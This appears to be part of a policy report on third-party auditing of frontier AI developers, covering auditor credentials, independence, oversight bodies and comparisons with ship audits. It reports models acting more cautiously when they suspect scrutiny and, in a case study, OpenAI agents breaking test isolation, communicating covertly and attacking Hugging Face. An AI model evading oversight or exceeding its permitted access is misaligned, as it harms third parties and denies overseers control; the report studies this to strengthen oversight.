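An annual audit can seem pointless when a developer releases a new model every month, and Brundage and colleagues accept that some of an audit's conclusions may become misleading within days or weeks. Even between releases, a developer can change a model's behavior without retraining it, for instance by loosening a filter or letting the model use a new tool.

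This objection is strongest against model evaluations. In the hypothetical audit, the four reruns provide no evidence about a fourteenth model. The finding that the company kept its promise for 11 of 13 models stays true because it is about the past, but it becomes weaker evidence of what the company will do next as its staff and procedures change.

One reply is to audit the organization, because release procedures, security and lines of authority usually change more slowly than models. Brundage and colleagues therefore suggest examining them once or twice a year. A new training run, a release or a serious incident would trigger an extra review, and software would continuously monitor what changes fastest, such as a model's behavior and settings. METR designed its Frontier Risk Report as a periodic review of companies that does not depend on release dates.

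Brundage and colleagues also want each finding to state the conditions under which it holds, such as the version of the model and its safeguards. If any of these conditions changed significantly, the finding would lapse until the auditor reviewed it again. But auditors and developers have not agreed on how large a change should count. A strict rule could require a new review after almost every update, and a company under a loose rule could keep an old certificate for a very different model. Much of the monitoring software also does not exist yet.

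Even a recent test may not show how a model normally behaves. In August 2026, Transluce reported that leading models act differently depending on who they think is using them. The effects were small on average, but the models tended to answer more cautiously when they thought the user worked for an AI company. Chiodo suggests sampling a model's work when it does not expect scrutiny. Jacob Steinhardt, who leads Transluce, warns that random samples of past use don't help anticipate new problems, so an auditor would still need tests designed to provoke them.

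## Should AI safety auditing become a credentialed profession?

Nobody needs a credential to audit a frontier AI developer, and Illinois will not require one when its annual audits begin in 2028. Several groups want to certify individual auditors, accredit the firms they work for, or create a body to supervise them. A credential could screen out unqualified auditors and deter dishonesty, since auditors could lose it. But the field has not agreed on what an auditor of frontier AI should know, so a certificate issued today would be weak evidence that its holder can do the work.

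### Certificates for individual auditors

In June 2025, specialists in law, engineering, ethics, standards and auditing met in Seville, Spain, and pledged to turn AI auditing into a profession. Their statement, reproduced in A-LIGN's *The Seville Declaration on the Professionalisation of AI Auditing* (2025), lists what the field lacked: consistent terms, clear limits on what an audit covers, professional standards, agreement on auditors' qualifications, and common methods and measures. The signatories promised to define the skills auditors need and their responsibilities to clients and the public. They planned to start with "minimum viable audit" frameworks for different uses of AI.

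The declaration sets no exam, entry requirement or penalty. It concerns AI systems in general and does not mention frontier models or catastrophic risk. A working group led by Patrick Sullivan of A-LIGN, a firm that sells compliance audits, has also written an Audit Body of Knowledge for the International Association of Algorithmic Auditors. Professions usually base their training and exams on this kind of document.

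Groves, Winecoff and Bogen (2025), in *Going pro?*, interviewed 15 specialists in AI auditing, model evaluation, technical standards and training. The interviewees broadly agreed that auditors need technical knowledge, legal knowledge and experience of risk management, but not on how much of each. Nearly all favored some form of certification or accreditation, and many thought their own organization was best placed to provide it.

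Several organizations already certify people in AI auditing or governance. The audit firm BABL AI and the nonprofit ForHumanity each train and certify AI auditors. ISACA, an association of information technology auditors, offers a certificate in AI auditing. The International Association of Privacy Professionals offers an AI governance certificate that grew out of its training for privacy staff. These programs share no entry requirement.

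The existing certificates are also broad. Groves and colleagues found that many programs treat assurance (their term for measuring and reporting how trustworthy an AI system is) as one skill that applies equally in healthcare, energy and finance. Some programs, including the privacy association's, are designed for people who manage AI inside a company. Such training could help an auditor trace who approved a model's release, but it is much weaker evidence that the auditor can tell whether a test for biological weapons risk measures the right thing, or whether a model is hiding an ability.

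Groves and colleagues recommend certifying people in separate tracks, with different levels for beginners and experienced practitioners. This would suit frontier AI, where one auditor might qualify to examine model tests and another to examine security or company records. Someone would still have to write the requirements for each track.

Britain has paid for some of this groundwork. *We Already Have a Framework for AI Assurance* (Brown, 2026) reports that the government convened a group to prepare a code of ethics and a skills framework after the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology published its *Trusted third-party AI assurance roadmap* (2025). The government also committed £11 million to an innovation fund for AI assurance. It left office in 2026, so its successor will decide how much of the plan to keep.

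### Accreditation for firms

An international standard for AI audit firms, ISO/IEC 42006, has existed since July 2025, but it covers a different kind of audit. It sets requirements for the certification bodies that companies hire to audit them under an older standard, ISO/IEC 42001, which describes how an organization should manage AI through its policies, risk procedures and documentation. Accreditation bodies can use ISO/IEC 42006 to check whether a certification body is competent, including whether its auditors have suitable skills.

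BSI (2025), Britain's national standards body, presented ISO/IEC 42006 as protection against "a 'wild west' of unchecked providers". Hundreds of British firms offer AI assurance, and AI developers provide many of these services, so BSI has good reason to worry about providers' independence. However, BSI also certifies companies under ISO/IEC 42001 and would benefit if customers preferred accredited certifiers.

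Accreditation under ISO/IEC 42006 can be no more informative than the audits accredited firms perform. Some people Groves and colleagues interviewed complained that ISO/IEC 42001 often requires a process to exist without requiring it to be any good. One auditor said that a company could satisfy certain criteria with a tiny effort or an enormous one, and that "if I could build a Walmart between the two, then it's not really useful."

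A developer in Illinois could offer its auditor's accreditation as some evidence of competence. But the state's law also requires experience with people who have technical expertise in frontier model safety, and an accreditation for auditing management systems would not establish that experience.

Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, describes a newer joint product from the AICPA, the American accountants' professional body, and AIUC, a company that insures AI. It combines SOC 2, an accountant's examination of a company's controls, with a certification that involves testing AI agents every quarter. Desai, whose own firm sells accredited AI assurance, calls this promising but warns that a better method cannot make up for an assessor who is unqualified or not independent. The product is also for AI agents, and a developer's safety framework covers much more.

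### Who would oversee the auditors?

Brundage and colleagues propose an "auditor of auditors" modeled on the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board. It would be a nonprofit that could revoke accreditation, and it would write its own standards to keep pace with the industry, subject to final government approval. A separate accreditation program, set up by the AI evaluation field, would have several tiers and endorsements for particular specialties, so an audit firm could earn an endorsement for cybersecurity without claiming any skill in biology.

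Two other parts of the plan would not need a new body. Brundage and colleagues want AI companies, philanthropists, investors and insurers to fund public analysis of the quality of existing audits. They also propose legal protection for good-faith safety research and auditing if auditors follow established best practices. This protection would give auditors a reason to meet professional standards even if no law required a license.

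Brundage has since worked on these ideas through AVERI, a nonprofit launched alongside the paper in January 2026. Kahn (2026) reports in *Former OpenAI policy chief creates nonprofit institute* that AVERI develops standards for audits but does not want to conduct them. This avoids one obvious conflict of interest, but AVERI's donors include AIUC, which has a commercial use for audits, and current and former employees of frontier AI companies.

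The Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026) proposes a federal clearinghouse, financed by industry fees, that would accredit auditors and assign them to audits. Neutral assignment would keep a company from choosing the most lenient accredited firm, which accreditation alone would not do. However, the fees would be opt-in, so a developer that wanted to avoid a strict auditor could presumably stay out unless a law or its customers required it to join.

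Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, proposed a different kind of body in July 2026. His proposal, *A Framework for Frontier AI and the Dawning of a New Age*, models the body on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), a private organization that regulates American stockbrokers under federal oversight. The new body's board would include independent technical experts and representatives of open-source AI. The industry would probably provide most of the funding, because testing frontier models requires expensive staff and a lot of computing power.

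The body would set benchmarks that determine which models count as frontier models. At first, developers would volunteer these models for review up to 30 days before release. Once the tests had proved reliable, a model would have to pass them before deployment in the United States. The body would design its first tests in consultation with developers and later write its own secret ones, so that developers could not train models to pass them. It could also coordinate a slowdown in development if the risks became serious enough.

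Hassabis's proposal is a plan for evaluating models. He would encourage developers to publish technical details, maintain strong security and vet important staff, but the proposal includes no routine check on whether a developer followed its own framework. He sets no qualifications for the outside auditors who would help with testing. The proposal borrows FINRA's funding model and legal status, but not its power to examine individual brokers and bar them from the business.

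Hassabis's company would be subject to the new body and help pay for it, which is a reason to look closely at who would sit on its board. But Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) reports that his rivals Dario Amodei of Anthropic and Sam Altman of OpenAI have also proposed bodies that would set standards, certify compliance and be able to restrict access to dangerous models.

| Proposal | Whom it covers | What it would add | What it leaves open |
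|---|---|---|---|
| Seville Declaration | AI auditors in general | Shared skills, methods and ethics | Exams, entry requirements and penalties |
| ISO/IEC 42006 | Bodies that certify AI management systems | Evidence that they can audit how a company manages AI | Whether they can judge frontier safety |
| Brundage and colleagues | Frontier AI auditors | Tiered accreditation and a supervisor that could revoke it | How best to replace payment by the audited company |
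| Federation of American Scientists | AI auditors | Accreditation and neutral assignment | Whether developers would opt in |
| Hassabis | Frontier models and their developers | Tests before release | Auditors' qualifications and checks on frameworks |

### What a credential could add

A credential could set a minimum level of competence. Under Illinois law, the developer initially decides whether its auditor is qualified, and neither the public nor a state official is well placed to challenge that decision. A shared credential requirement would at least exclude a firm that had never tested a model, or one whose engineers had never checked a company's records against its claims. Groves and colleagues add that customers may find it easier to trust a small, unfamiliar firm if it has an accreditation they recognize.

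Professional status can also give an auditor duties to people other than the client. Suppose an auditor discovers that a developer released an untested model, and the developer asks the auditor to leave this out of the public report because the contract covers only "major releases". An ordinary contractor might agree, but a member of a profession with a code of ethics could reply that signing a misleading report would break the code and that any other member would also have to refuse. The Seville signatories listed responsibilities to the public ahead of those to clients, but have not yet turned them into enforceable rules.

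The threat of losing a credential would make those duties more credible. Groves and colleagues conclude that any certification scheme will need a way to deal with malpractice, and two of their interviewees suggested that regulators do this. Illinois's law has no penalty for auditors, so an auditor that certifies something false mainly risks its reputation.

The threat of losing accreditation is weaker for an auditor that relies heavily on one client. Imagine a firm that earns $5 million a year from audits, including $500,000 from a developer where it finds a serious violation. The firm expects to lose that client if it reports the violation. If it hides the violation and an overseer finds out, it loses its accreditation and the whole $5 million. Considering only one year's income, the firm is better off reporting if the chance of getting caught is above 10%, the client's share of its income.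 For a specialist that gets half its income from one developer, the chance would have to be above 50%.

There are only a few large frontier developers, so some specialist auditors will probably depend heavily on one or two of them. An overseer that relied only on the threat of revocation would have to recheck a large share of these auditors' work to deter them. The same threat did little in Gujarat, where hardly anyone rechecked the auditors' work.

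### Why a credential might not work

The most basic difficulty is deciding what to put in the exam. *Proposals for Third-Party AI Assessment in 2026* (Gueorguieva, Bogen and O’Shaughnessy, 2026) says it is still notoriously difficult to build evaluations that reliably measure what assessors want them to measure. An exam can test whether candidates know the accepted method, but much of frontier safety has no accepted method.

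What counts as competent testing also keeps changing. In guidance for outside evaluators, summarized in Fathom's *Independent Verification Goes Mainstream*, OpenAI emphasizes that a model's abilities depend on the tools, memory and computing budget it has. An auditor trained only to question a model in a chat window could badly underestimate what it can do as an agent. Groves and colleagues write that narrow requirements go out of date quickly, particularly for frontier AI, while requirements broad enough to last may not mean much.

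Few people have the necessary mix of technical and governance skills, and AI developers can afford to hire them away. Kahn reports that Brundage's answer is to build "dream teams" from audit firms, cybersecurity companies, AI safety nonprofits and universities. This approach favors accrediting the firm or the team. If every member had to hold a general AI auditing certificate, a biologist needed for one test might decide it wasn't worth the trouble.

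Experienced auditors may not seek certification either. One of Groves and colleagues' interviewees said that many people "in the trenches" had plenty of expertise and did not need another certification. If those people stay away, a certificate could become a sign of inexperience.

Entry requirements could also give much of the market to large accounting firms, which can spread the cost of training and paperwork over many clients. BSI expects the Big Four to launch AI auditing programs, and Brundage told Kahn that existing audit firms could move into the field. One advantage of a firm with thousands of clients is that it can more easily afford to lose one. But it may also sell the developer tax advice or consulting, so a harsh audit could cost it more than the audit fee. Small organizations such as METR, which have done much of the closest outside work on frontier models, might struggle to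 meet rules written for accountants.

A credential can also lead people to trust an audit more than they should. In a British survey that Groves and colleagues cite, 53% of respondents wrongly believed that AI tools already had to be certified before reaching the market. BSI reports that 63% of senior leaders would trust AI tools more if an external organization had validated them. Neither figure is about frontier audits, but both suggest that a certificate would reassure many people even if they didn't know what it covered.

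New York City's law on AI hiring tools shows how narrow a legally required audit can be. It requires an independent bias audit that compares how often a tool selects people from different groups. Several of Groves and colleagues' interviewees thought this was an inadequate measure of the risks, and one pointed out that it doesn't measure accuracy. A tool that picked applicants at random would do well on the audit, because each group would have about the same chance of selection. Better credentials for auditors would not fix this, because the law specifies what to measure.

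### NetChoice's objection to the Illinois audit

Shortly before Illinois's SB 315 passed, the technology trade association NetChoice called the bill's audit requirement an "impossible compliance obligation" (*Testimony in Opposition to Illinois SB 315*, 2026). NetChoice argued that frontier safety auditing had no recognized standards, certified auditors, licensing or established method. It said the bill would punish companies for not having an audit that nobody knew how to perform, and that the bill contained no plan for developing the missing standards.

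NetChoice also criticized the bill's wording. It asked whether a 0.1% chance of catastrophe would be "unreasonable", and whether "meaningful" human oversight meant reviewing every decision or every tenth one. It argued that an auditor could not judge compliance with these terms if the law did not define them. It asked legislators to remove the audit, or to study first whether the necessary standards and evaluators existed or could be developed. Virginia has chosen to begin with a study.

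The testimony was dated May 26, 2026, and the Illinois House passed the bill the next day with the audit still in it.

People who favor mandatory audits answer this kind of objection by arguing that qualified auditors will not appear until someone has to hire them. The California committee that added an audit requirement to SB 53 in 2025 made this argument and allowed more than four years for the market to develop. An interviewee who works on certifying AI auditors told Groves and colleagues that a mandate starting in 2027 would leave "a couple of years to build up the ecosystem". The interviewee also thought that companies would keep their work in better order if they knew someone would check it every year. Illinois allowed less time than either of these plans, with about 18 months between the governor's signature and the start of the audit requirement.

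NetChoice was right that Illinois has no process for writing audit standards, but "impossible" is too strong. The law requires demonstrated competence, so a developer can hire an auditor who isn't certified. Much of the work consists of comparing a developer's records with its framework. For example, an auditor can check whether a test took place before a release without deciding how much risk is reasonable. The $3 million penalty that NetChoice cited applies only to repeat violations.

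### Does the profession already exist?

Brown, who works at BABL AI, argues that AI auditing needs new technical content but not a new profession. Accountants already have an international standard, ISAE 3000, for checking claims about things other than past financial results. Related standards cover how an audit firm controls the quality of its work. Brown thinks inventing new rules on independence, evidence and reports would waste time, and the new rules might be weaker.

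ISAE 3000 identifies five roles, which would fit an Illinois audit as follows:

- The responsible party is the developer, whose conduct is under examination.
- The measurer or evaluator compares that conduct with the criteria. This could be the developer or a technical firm.
- The engaging party commissions the audit. In Illinois this is the developer again.
- The practitioner is the independent auditor.
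- The intended users are the people who rely on the report, such as state officials and the public.

The auditor needs criteria that are relevant, complete, reliable, neutral and understandable. A promise to apply "appropriate safeguards" would not qualify until someone defined "appropriate".

The standard also offers two strengths of conclusion. With reasonable assurance, the auditor gives a positive opinion, such as "the company tested every model before release". With limited assurance, the auditor reports only whether anything came to light that suggests the company's claim is materially wrong. A reader should put more trust in the positive opinion, which requires more evidence. (The AI Assurance Levels of Brundage and colleagues serve a similar purpose but depend much more on the auditor's access.)

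The EU has already tried this approach in the audits required by the Digital Services Act. The European Commission based the audit method on ISAE 3000 and asked for reasonable assurance. BABL AI had lobbied for this, and Brown considers the result a success. Audit firms could assess whether a platform had a risk process and followed its own policies. They struggled to assess how the platforms' algorithms behaved, because there were hardly any accepted criteria and each firm had to develop its own.

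Brown acknowledges that ISAE 3000 leaves three gaps for AI. There are few established criteria for claims about safety or fairness, few people have both assurance and technical skills, and auditors have little guidance on systems that give different answers to the same question. The last gap can make a large practical difference because ISAE 3000 requires "sufficient" evidence but does not specify how many attempts are enough. If a model gives dangerous instructions once in every 1,000 attempts, an auditor who makes 300 attempts has about a 74% chance of never seeing them. With 3,000 attempts, that chance falls to about 5%.

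Brown's argument is persuasive on how to run and report an audit, and California's AB 1405 adopts part of it by letting licensed accountants follow their own profession's standards. The argument also weakens NetChoice's claim that an auditor would have nothing to follow, but it is less convincing on independence. ISAE 3000 requires the auditor to be independent of the company but lets the company commission the audit, so a developer in Illinois can hold three of the five roles. Professional rules may help an auditor resist client pressure, but the client can still replace the auditor the next year.

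### Setting conditions for the audit itself

Some proposals would regulate the relationship between auditor and developer and leave credentials for later. More than 100 researchers, practitioners and leaders of organizations signed the AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), an open letter about evaluators who work inside AI companies. It would bar a frontier developer from owning or governing the evaluating organization, doing other significant business with it, or making its payment depend on the findings. The evaluator would have full editorial control over its work and be open about its methods, access and the terms of the arrangement.

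Outsiders could check several of these conditions from contracts and ownership records, without agreeing on what an exam should cover. The ban on other significant business would probably exclude an accounting firm that earned large consulting fees from the same developer, even if the firm held every available accreditation. However, an evaluator could meet all the conditions and still be bad at the job.

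The letter's partial answer is to have several organizations with deep expertise examine the most important risks and let them explain where they disagree. In an unsettled field, this may be more informative than a single certificate. If one team concludes that a model could help a novice make a weapon and another finds it could not, readers learn that the science is uncertain, and both teams have to defend their methods.

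Even independent and capable assessors can examine the wrong things. *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right* (Center for Democracy and Technology, 2026) sets out eight conditions for effective assessment. It warns that a badly designed system could overlook the most important sources of risk or neglect the harms that affect people most. Such a system could also protect AI companies more than the public, as the legal defense in an early version of California's SB 813 might have done. The paper also notes that New York City's hiring audits appear to have been too narrow to change employers' behavior much.

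Desai wants the companies that signed the White House accord to agree on minimum qualifications for assessors, disclosure of conflicts of interest, published methods and independent review of the assessors' work. Reports would also have to describe what the assessor did not examine. The companies could write most of these terms into their assessors' contracts without waiting for a new law or a professional body.

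## Which parts of the two older systems would carry over to AI?

A certified planner's main task, reading a plan critically before the company adopts it, would carry over to AI fairly easily. The ship auditor's power over certificates would be harder to copy. This table compares both roles with the auditors in California's vetoed SB 1047 and Illinois's SB 315.

| | Certified planner | Ship auditor | SB 1047's auditor | Illinois's auditor |
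|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who is qualified? | A person the state has certified, by exam or experience | A trained auditor with technical or seagoing experience, usually from an organization the flag state authorizes | The bill set no qualifications; state rules were due up to a year after the first audits | A firm with "demonstrated competence"; no license |
| Who chooses and pays? | The company, which may employ the planner | The shipping company, in most cases | The developer | The developer, but the fee cannot depend on the result |
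| What does the checker attest to? | The plan meets the rules and shows a good-faith effort | The company and crew follow an approved safety system | Whether the developer met all its main duties, including reasonable care | Whether the developer substantially complied with the act's section on frameworks |
| Who sees the result? | The state and local residents see a summary of the plan | The company; the flag state hears about major failures | The public, with redactions; the attorney general could request the full report | The public and the state, with redactions |
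| Who checks the checker? | The state, which can revoke the certificate but rarely acts | The flag state; port inspectors also recheck ships | The attorney general, who could seek fines for false statements | Nobody directly |

### A signature or a certificate

The certified planner reviews a plan, may work for the company that wrote it, and has no say in what the company does next. The ship auditor also checks what happens on board and can withhold a certificate the ship needs to trade, so the shipping company has an immediate reason to fix a serious fault.

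Illinois's auditor will check conduct, as a ship auditor does, but has no certificate to withhold. A developer that fails its audit can keep selling its models while the attorney general decides whether to sue.

Illinois has one requirement that lawmakers could turn into something like a ship's certificate. From January 1, 2027, a large frontier developer must have a current disclosure statement on file to develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in the state. The statement gives details such as the company's address and major owners, and the developer must renew it every year. Lawmakers could make renewal depend on a satisfactory audit. They would also need to raise the penalty, which is $1,000 a day according to METR's (2026) comparison of the frontier AI laws. At that rate, a developer that ignored the rule for a year would owe $365,000, less than 0.1% of the revenue of the smallest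 company the rule covers.

An auditor might hesitate to use such a power because withdrawing a popular model could disrupt thousands of businesses, whereas holding a cargo ship in port delays one voyage. The developer would also press the auditor to call the failure minor. The shipping rules reduce this problem by grading failures and giving companies up to three months to correct ordinary ones. An AI rule could similarly leave existing models running and block only the next release until the developer had corrected a major failure.

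### What the older systems depend on

A certified planner can spot a missing cost analysis because Massachusetts specifies what a plan must contain, down to the amount of each chemical per unit of product. The American frontier AI laws list ten subjects for a framework, but AI has no comparable units. Brundage and colleagues report that organizations differ widely on what counts as a dangerous capability or an acceptable risk, and often do not specify what counts as passing a test.

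Lawmakers could close part of this gap even while the science is unsettled. They could require the framework to name, for each threshold, the test, the result that triggers action, the safeguard that follows and the person who decides. A reviewer could check for these four items as easily as a planner checks for a cost analysis.

Ship auditors also rely on the technical rules that underlie the safety plan. In the earlier example of the fire pump that would not start, those rules already required a cargo ship to have one. AI has few such rules. Transparency Coalition's *These three states laid the foundation for third-party audits* describes a 2023 framework from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology as the only generally recognized framework for managing AI risk, and it is voluntary.

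The EU's code of practice is more specific in places. It requires signatories to protect their models at least against outside attackers who don't work for a government and against insiders, including a model that tries to copy itself out of the company. Ordinary corporate security has mature audit standards, but Brundage and colleagues found that methods for assessing the protection of model weights were much less developed. For now, an AI auditor would mostly check whether a developer follows its own rules.

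Both older systems have a second check, by government. Massachusetts officials can demand a factory's full plan, and port inspectors can detain a ship even if its certificates are in order. California has no routine check of this kind, and Illinois officials will receive only a redacted version of the auditor's report. Governments employ people who could recheck an audit. Britain's AI Security Institute had more than 100 technical staff in January 2026, but its job is to test models.

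The European AI Office comes closest to providing a second check. Signatories to the EU code must share their frameworks with the office and send it a report before putting one of their most capable models on the market. The office gained enforcement powers in August 2026. It could notice if a developer's account in Europe contradicted the one the developer published in Illinois, but comparing the two would not reveal a fault left out of both.

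### How many clients would an AI auditor have?

Auditors can report bad news more freely if they have many clients, but there are very few frontier AI developers to audit. KPMG's *State AI Safety Laws* says only a few companies may currently meet the thresholds. METR names OpenAI, Google, Anthropic and xAI among the developers the laws govern.

Epoch AI projects that about 30 notable models will have been trained with more than 10^26 operations by the start of 2027. If each developer had made three to six of them, there would be roughly five to ten developers, though some might fall below the revenue threshold. The example below assumes eight developers, each paying $1 million a year, the low end of what Brundage and colleagues expect a moderately thorough audit to cost.

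| How audit firms divide the eight developers | Each firm's audit income | Share lost if one client leaves |
|---|---|---|
| One firm audits all eight | $8 million | 12.5% |
| Two firms audit four each | $4 million | 25% |
| Four firms audit two each | $2 million | 50% |
| Eight firms audit one each | $1 million | 100% |

Even a firm with a monopoly would lose an eighth of its audit income by offending one developer, and competition makes each firm more dependent on each of its clients. In January 2026, Brundage and colleagues estimated that Apollo Research had 15 to 20 staff. If a firm of 20 people got all its income from two equal clients, losing one would remove the money that pays ten of them.

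By comparison, an organization that audited 1,000 ships for equal fees would lose 2% of that income if an owner with 20 ships left. Commercial pressure still seems to weaken ship audits, so a large market does not solve the problem by itself.

Massachusetts has a much smaller market, with fewer than four reporting companies for each general practice planner. Some of those companies use their own employees as planners, so presumably many general practice planners earn most of their income from other work.

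A damaged reputation can hurt an auditor more than losing a client. Transparency Coalition cites the accounting firm Arthur Andersen, which approved Enron's accounts and collapsed as a result. But perhaps nobody will look closely at an AI audit unless something goes wrong.

Removing the fee would not make an assessor fully independent either. METR took no payment from OpenAI for its part in investigating the Hugging Face break-in but, like other assessors, it needs developers' cooperation to see their future models. Brundage and colleagues warn that this need can discourage assessors from publishing unwelcome findings.

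More frequent checks would create more work without adding clients. The Information's *Anthropic Splits From Google, OpenAI Over State AI Safety Bill* describes a Massachusetts Senate proposal that would make large developers hire independent evaluators every four months. Eight developers would then need 24 assessments a year. *California bill would place third-party safety auditors in major AI companies* (Washenko, 2026) reports that California's ASSURE Act would extend the state's AI rules to more companies, which might help more by adding clients.

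Brundage and colleagues suggest that the money for a common pool like the one in the Gujarat experiment could come from insurers, a regulator-run fund or an industry levy. They do not recommend one yet because there is so little evidence about how well these options work.

### The break-in at Hugging Face

*Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) found that in July 2026, about 700 OpenAI agents that were supposed to work in isolation during a cybersecurity test worked together to attack Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. None of the three checks discussed here applied to OpenAI at the time, so we can only infer from each check's rules what it would have covered.

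A planner's signature would have applied to the framework. The planner could have asked whether the framework covered agents in internal tests as well as in products, and what analysis supported the belief that the agents were isolated. Comparing OpenAI's plan with its systems might have revealed an omission like the missing vapor in the solvent example. But the signature would have dated from the framework's last revision and would not have shown whether the isolation worked in July.

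**A ship-style audit** would also have covered what happened in practice. The auditor could have asked staff to demonstrate that the agents were isolated, as the ship auditor asked to see the fire pump running. OpenAI later disclosed that agents had already been using unauthorized message boards during training since May. If staff had recorded this by June, an auditor could have called it a major non-conformity and halted similar tests until OpenAI corrected it. If staff had not noticed it, an auditor working from a sample of records would probably have missed it too.

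An Illinois auditor would have checked whether OpenAI followed its framework, which must address the risk that models used inside the company will circumvent oversight. The auditor could have reported any safeguard that OpenAI had promised but skipped. However, the framework only has to cover catastrophic risks, so OpenAI could have argued that its commitments did not apply to a break-in on this scale.

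The Illinois General Assembly's definition of a critical safety incident is similarly open to argument. It covers a model deceiving its developer to get around controls, but only if the deception shows a materially greater catastrophic risk and happens outside a test designed to elicit the behavior. OpenAI's test was designed to elicit hacking, and lawyers could disagree about whether that included what these agents did. The auditor might also have arrived months after the attack.

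#### Investigating after the event

Wijk and Cotra work for METR, and Greenblatt is chief scientist at Redwood Research, an AI safety organization. The three were investigating one event, not auditing the company. They and OpenAI agreed on seven questions, including which models took part, what the agents did and why, and whether they tried to conceal it. The original plan allowed two days on site, but OpenAI invited the investigators back twice, for a total of six days.

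The investigators had about 1,300 records of agents' work, far too much to read in that time. They relied heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol to analyze the records, although agents running on that model had taken part in the attack. They could not test the main model involved because OpenAI had shut it down. OpenAI could redact any non-public information, but Wijk and colleagues wrote that it removed nothing important to their conclusions, except where they noted otherwise.

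The agreement excluded how well OpenAI's safeguards worked, how well it had investigated the attack, and what it planned to fix. An auditor would need to examine all three. The investigation produced a detailed account of the agents' behavior but no finding on whether OpenAI had followed its framework.

Shipping investigators have a wider remit. After El Faro sank, they examined both the operator and the government's oversight. One commenter on the LessWrong page for *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning* wanted AI investigators to have the same access as the National Transportation Safety Board, and suggested that lawmakers require this after sufficiently serious incidents. According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*, METR has called on companies to log incidents systematically and investigate the worst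 ones in depth, ideally led by independent researchers.

These investigations could also help people judge audits. The IMO's panel had 65 accident reports to study, so it could look for faults that ship audits might have caught. Researchers will need a similar collection for AI before they can tell what AI audits miss.

### Combining the two systems

A developer could have a certified employee sign its framework and an outside auditor check whether the company followed it. The employee would attest that the framework covered every required subject, that an outsider could check each commitment, and that the company had done the analysis behind it in good faith. Because the employee works at the company all year, they could also review each revision, which would help when models change faster than annual audits can follow. The employee's checks would give the auditor a clearer document to start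 with.

The main objection is that the employee would get a salary, and perhaps shares, from the company whose plan needed a signature. Some certified planners in Massachusetts already treat the work as a formality. Losing the certificate would be a weaker threat than losing the job, especially if only about eight companies employed people to sign frameworks. Lawmakers could require a developer to tell the state whenever a signer refused to sign or left the post. That would make it harder to quietly replace a signer who refused, but it would not protect the signer's career.

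Another combination would borrow the shipping industry's interim certificates. A state-authorized organization would review the plan for a new model and issue a certificate lasting a few months. To get a full certificate, the developer would have to produce records showing that it had followed the plan. Virginia might eventually supply the authorized organizations, since Transparency Coalition expects the state's legislators to consider in early 2027 a bill to license AI auditors. The weakness is that a dangerous model could do its damage during the interim period, when the auditor had checked little more than the plan, whereas a new ship has to meet technical rules before it sails.

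California could also pair the ASSURE Act's embedded evaluators with an annual auditor. The evaluators would see decisions as they were made, and the auditor would bring a fresh view and check the evaluators' access. Finding enough people would be difficult. A team of six, like METR's at Anthropic, at each of eight developers would require 48 evaluators, more than twice Apollo Research's staff at the start of 2026. At that time, Brundage and colleagues estimated that specialist organizations and government institutes had only a few hundred full-time employees working on frontier AI safety assessment.

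A fourth option is for developers to keep hiring their own auditors while a government office rechecks the work. The small number of developers helps here, because the office would have only about eight audits a year to review. It could read every report in full and repeat part of each audit, so an auditor who hid a serious violation would be at high risk of exposure. Illinois would first have to give officials a clear right to the unredacted reports and the evidence behind them.

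A government with enough experts to recheck eight audits could reasonably consider conducting the audits itself, as Britain does for its ships. Rechecking takes fewer people because the government office can concentrate on the most important findings. But if the office had to repeat most of the work before it could trust the result, the private audit would add cost with little benefit.
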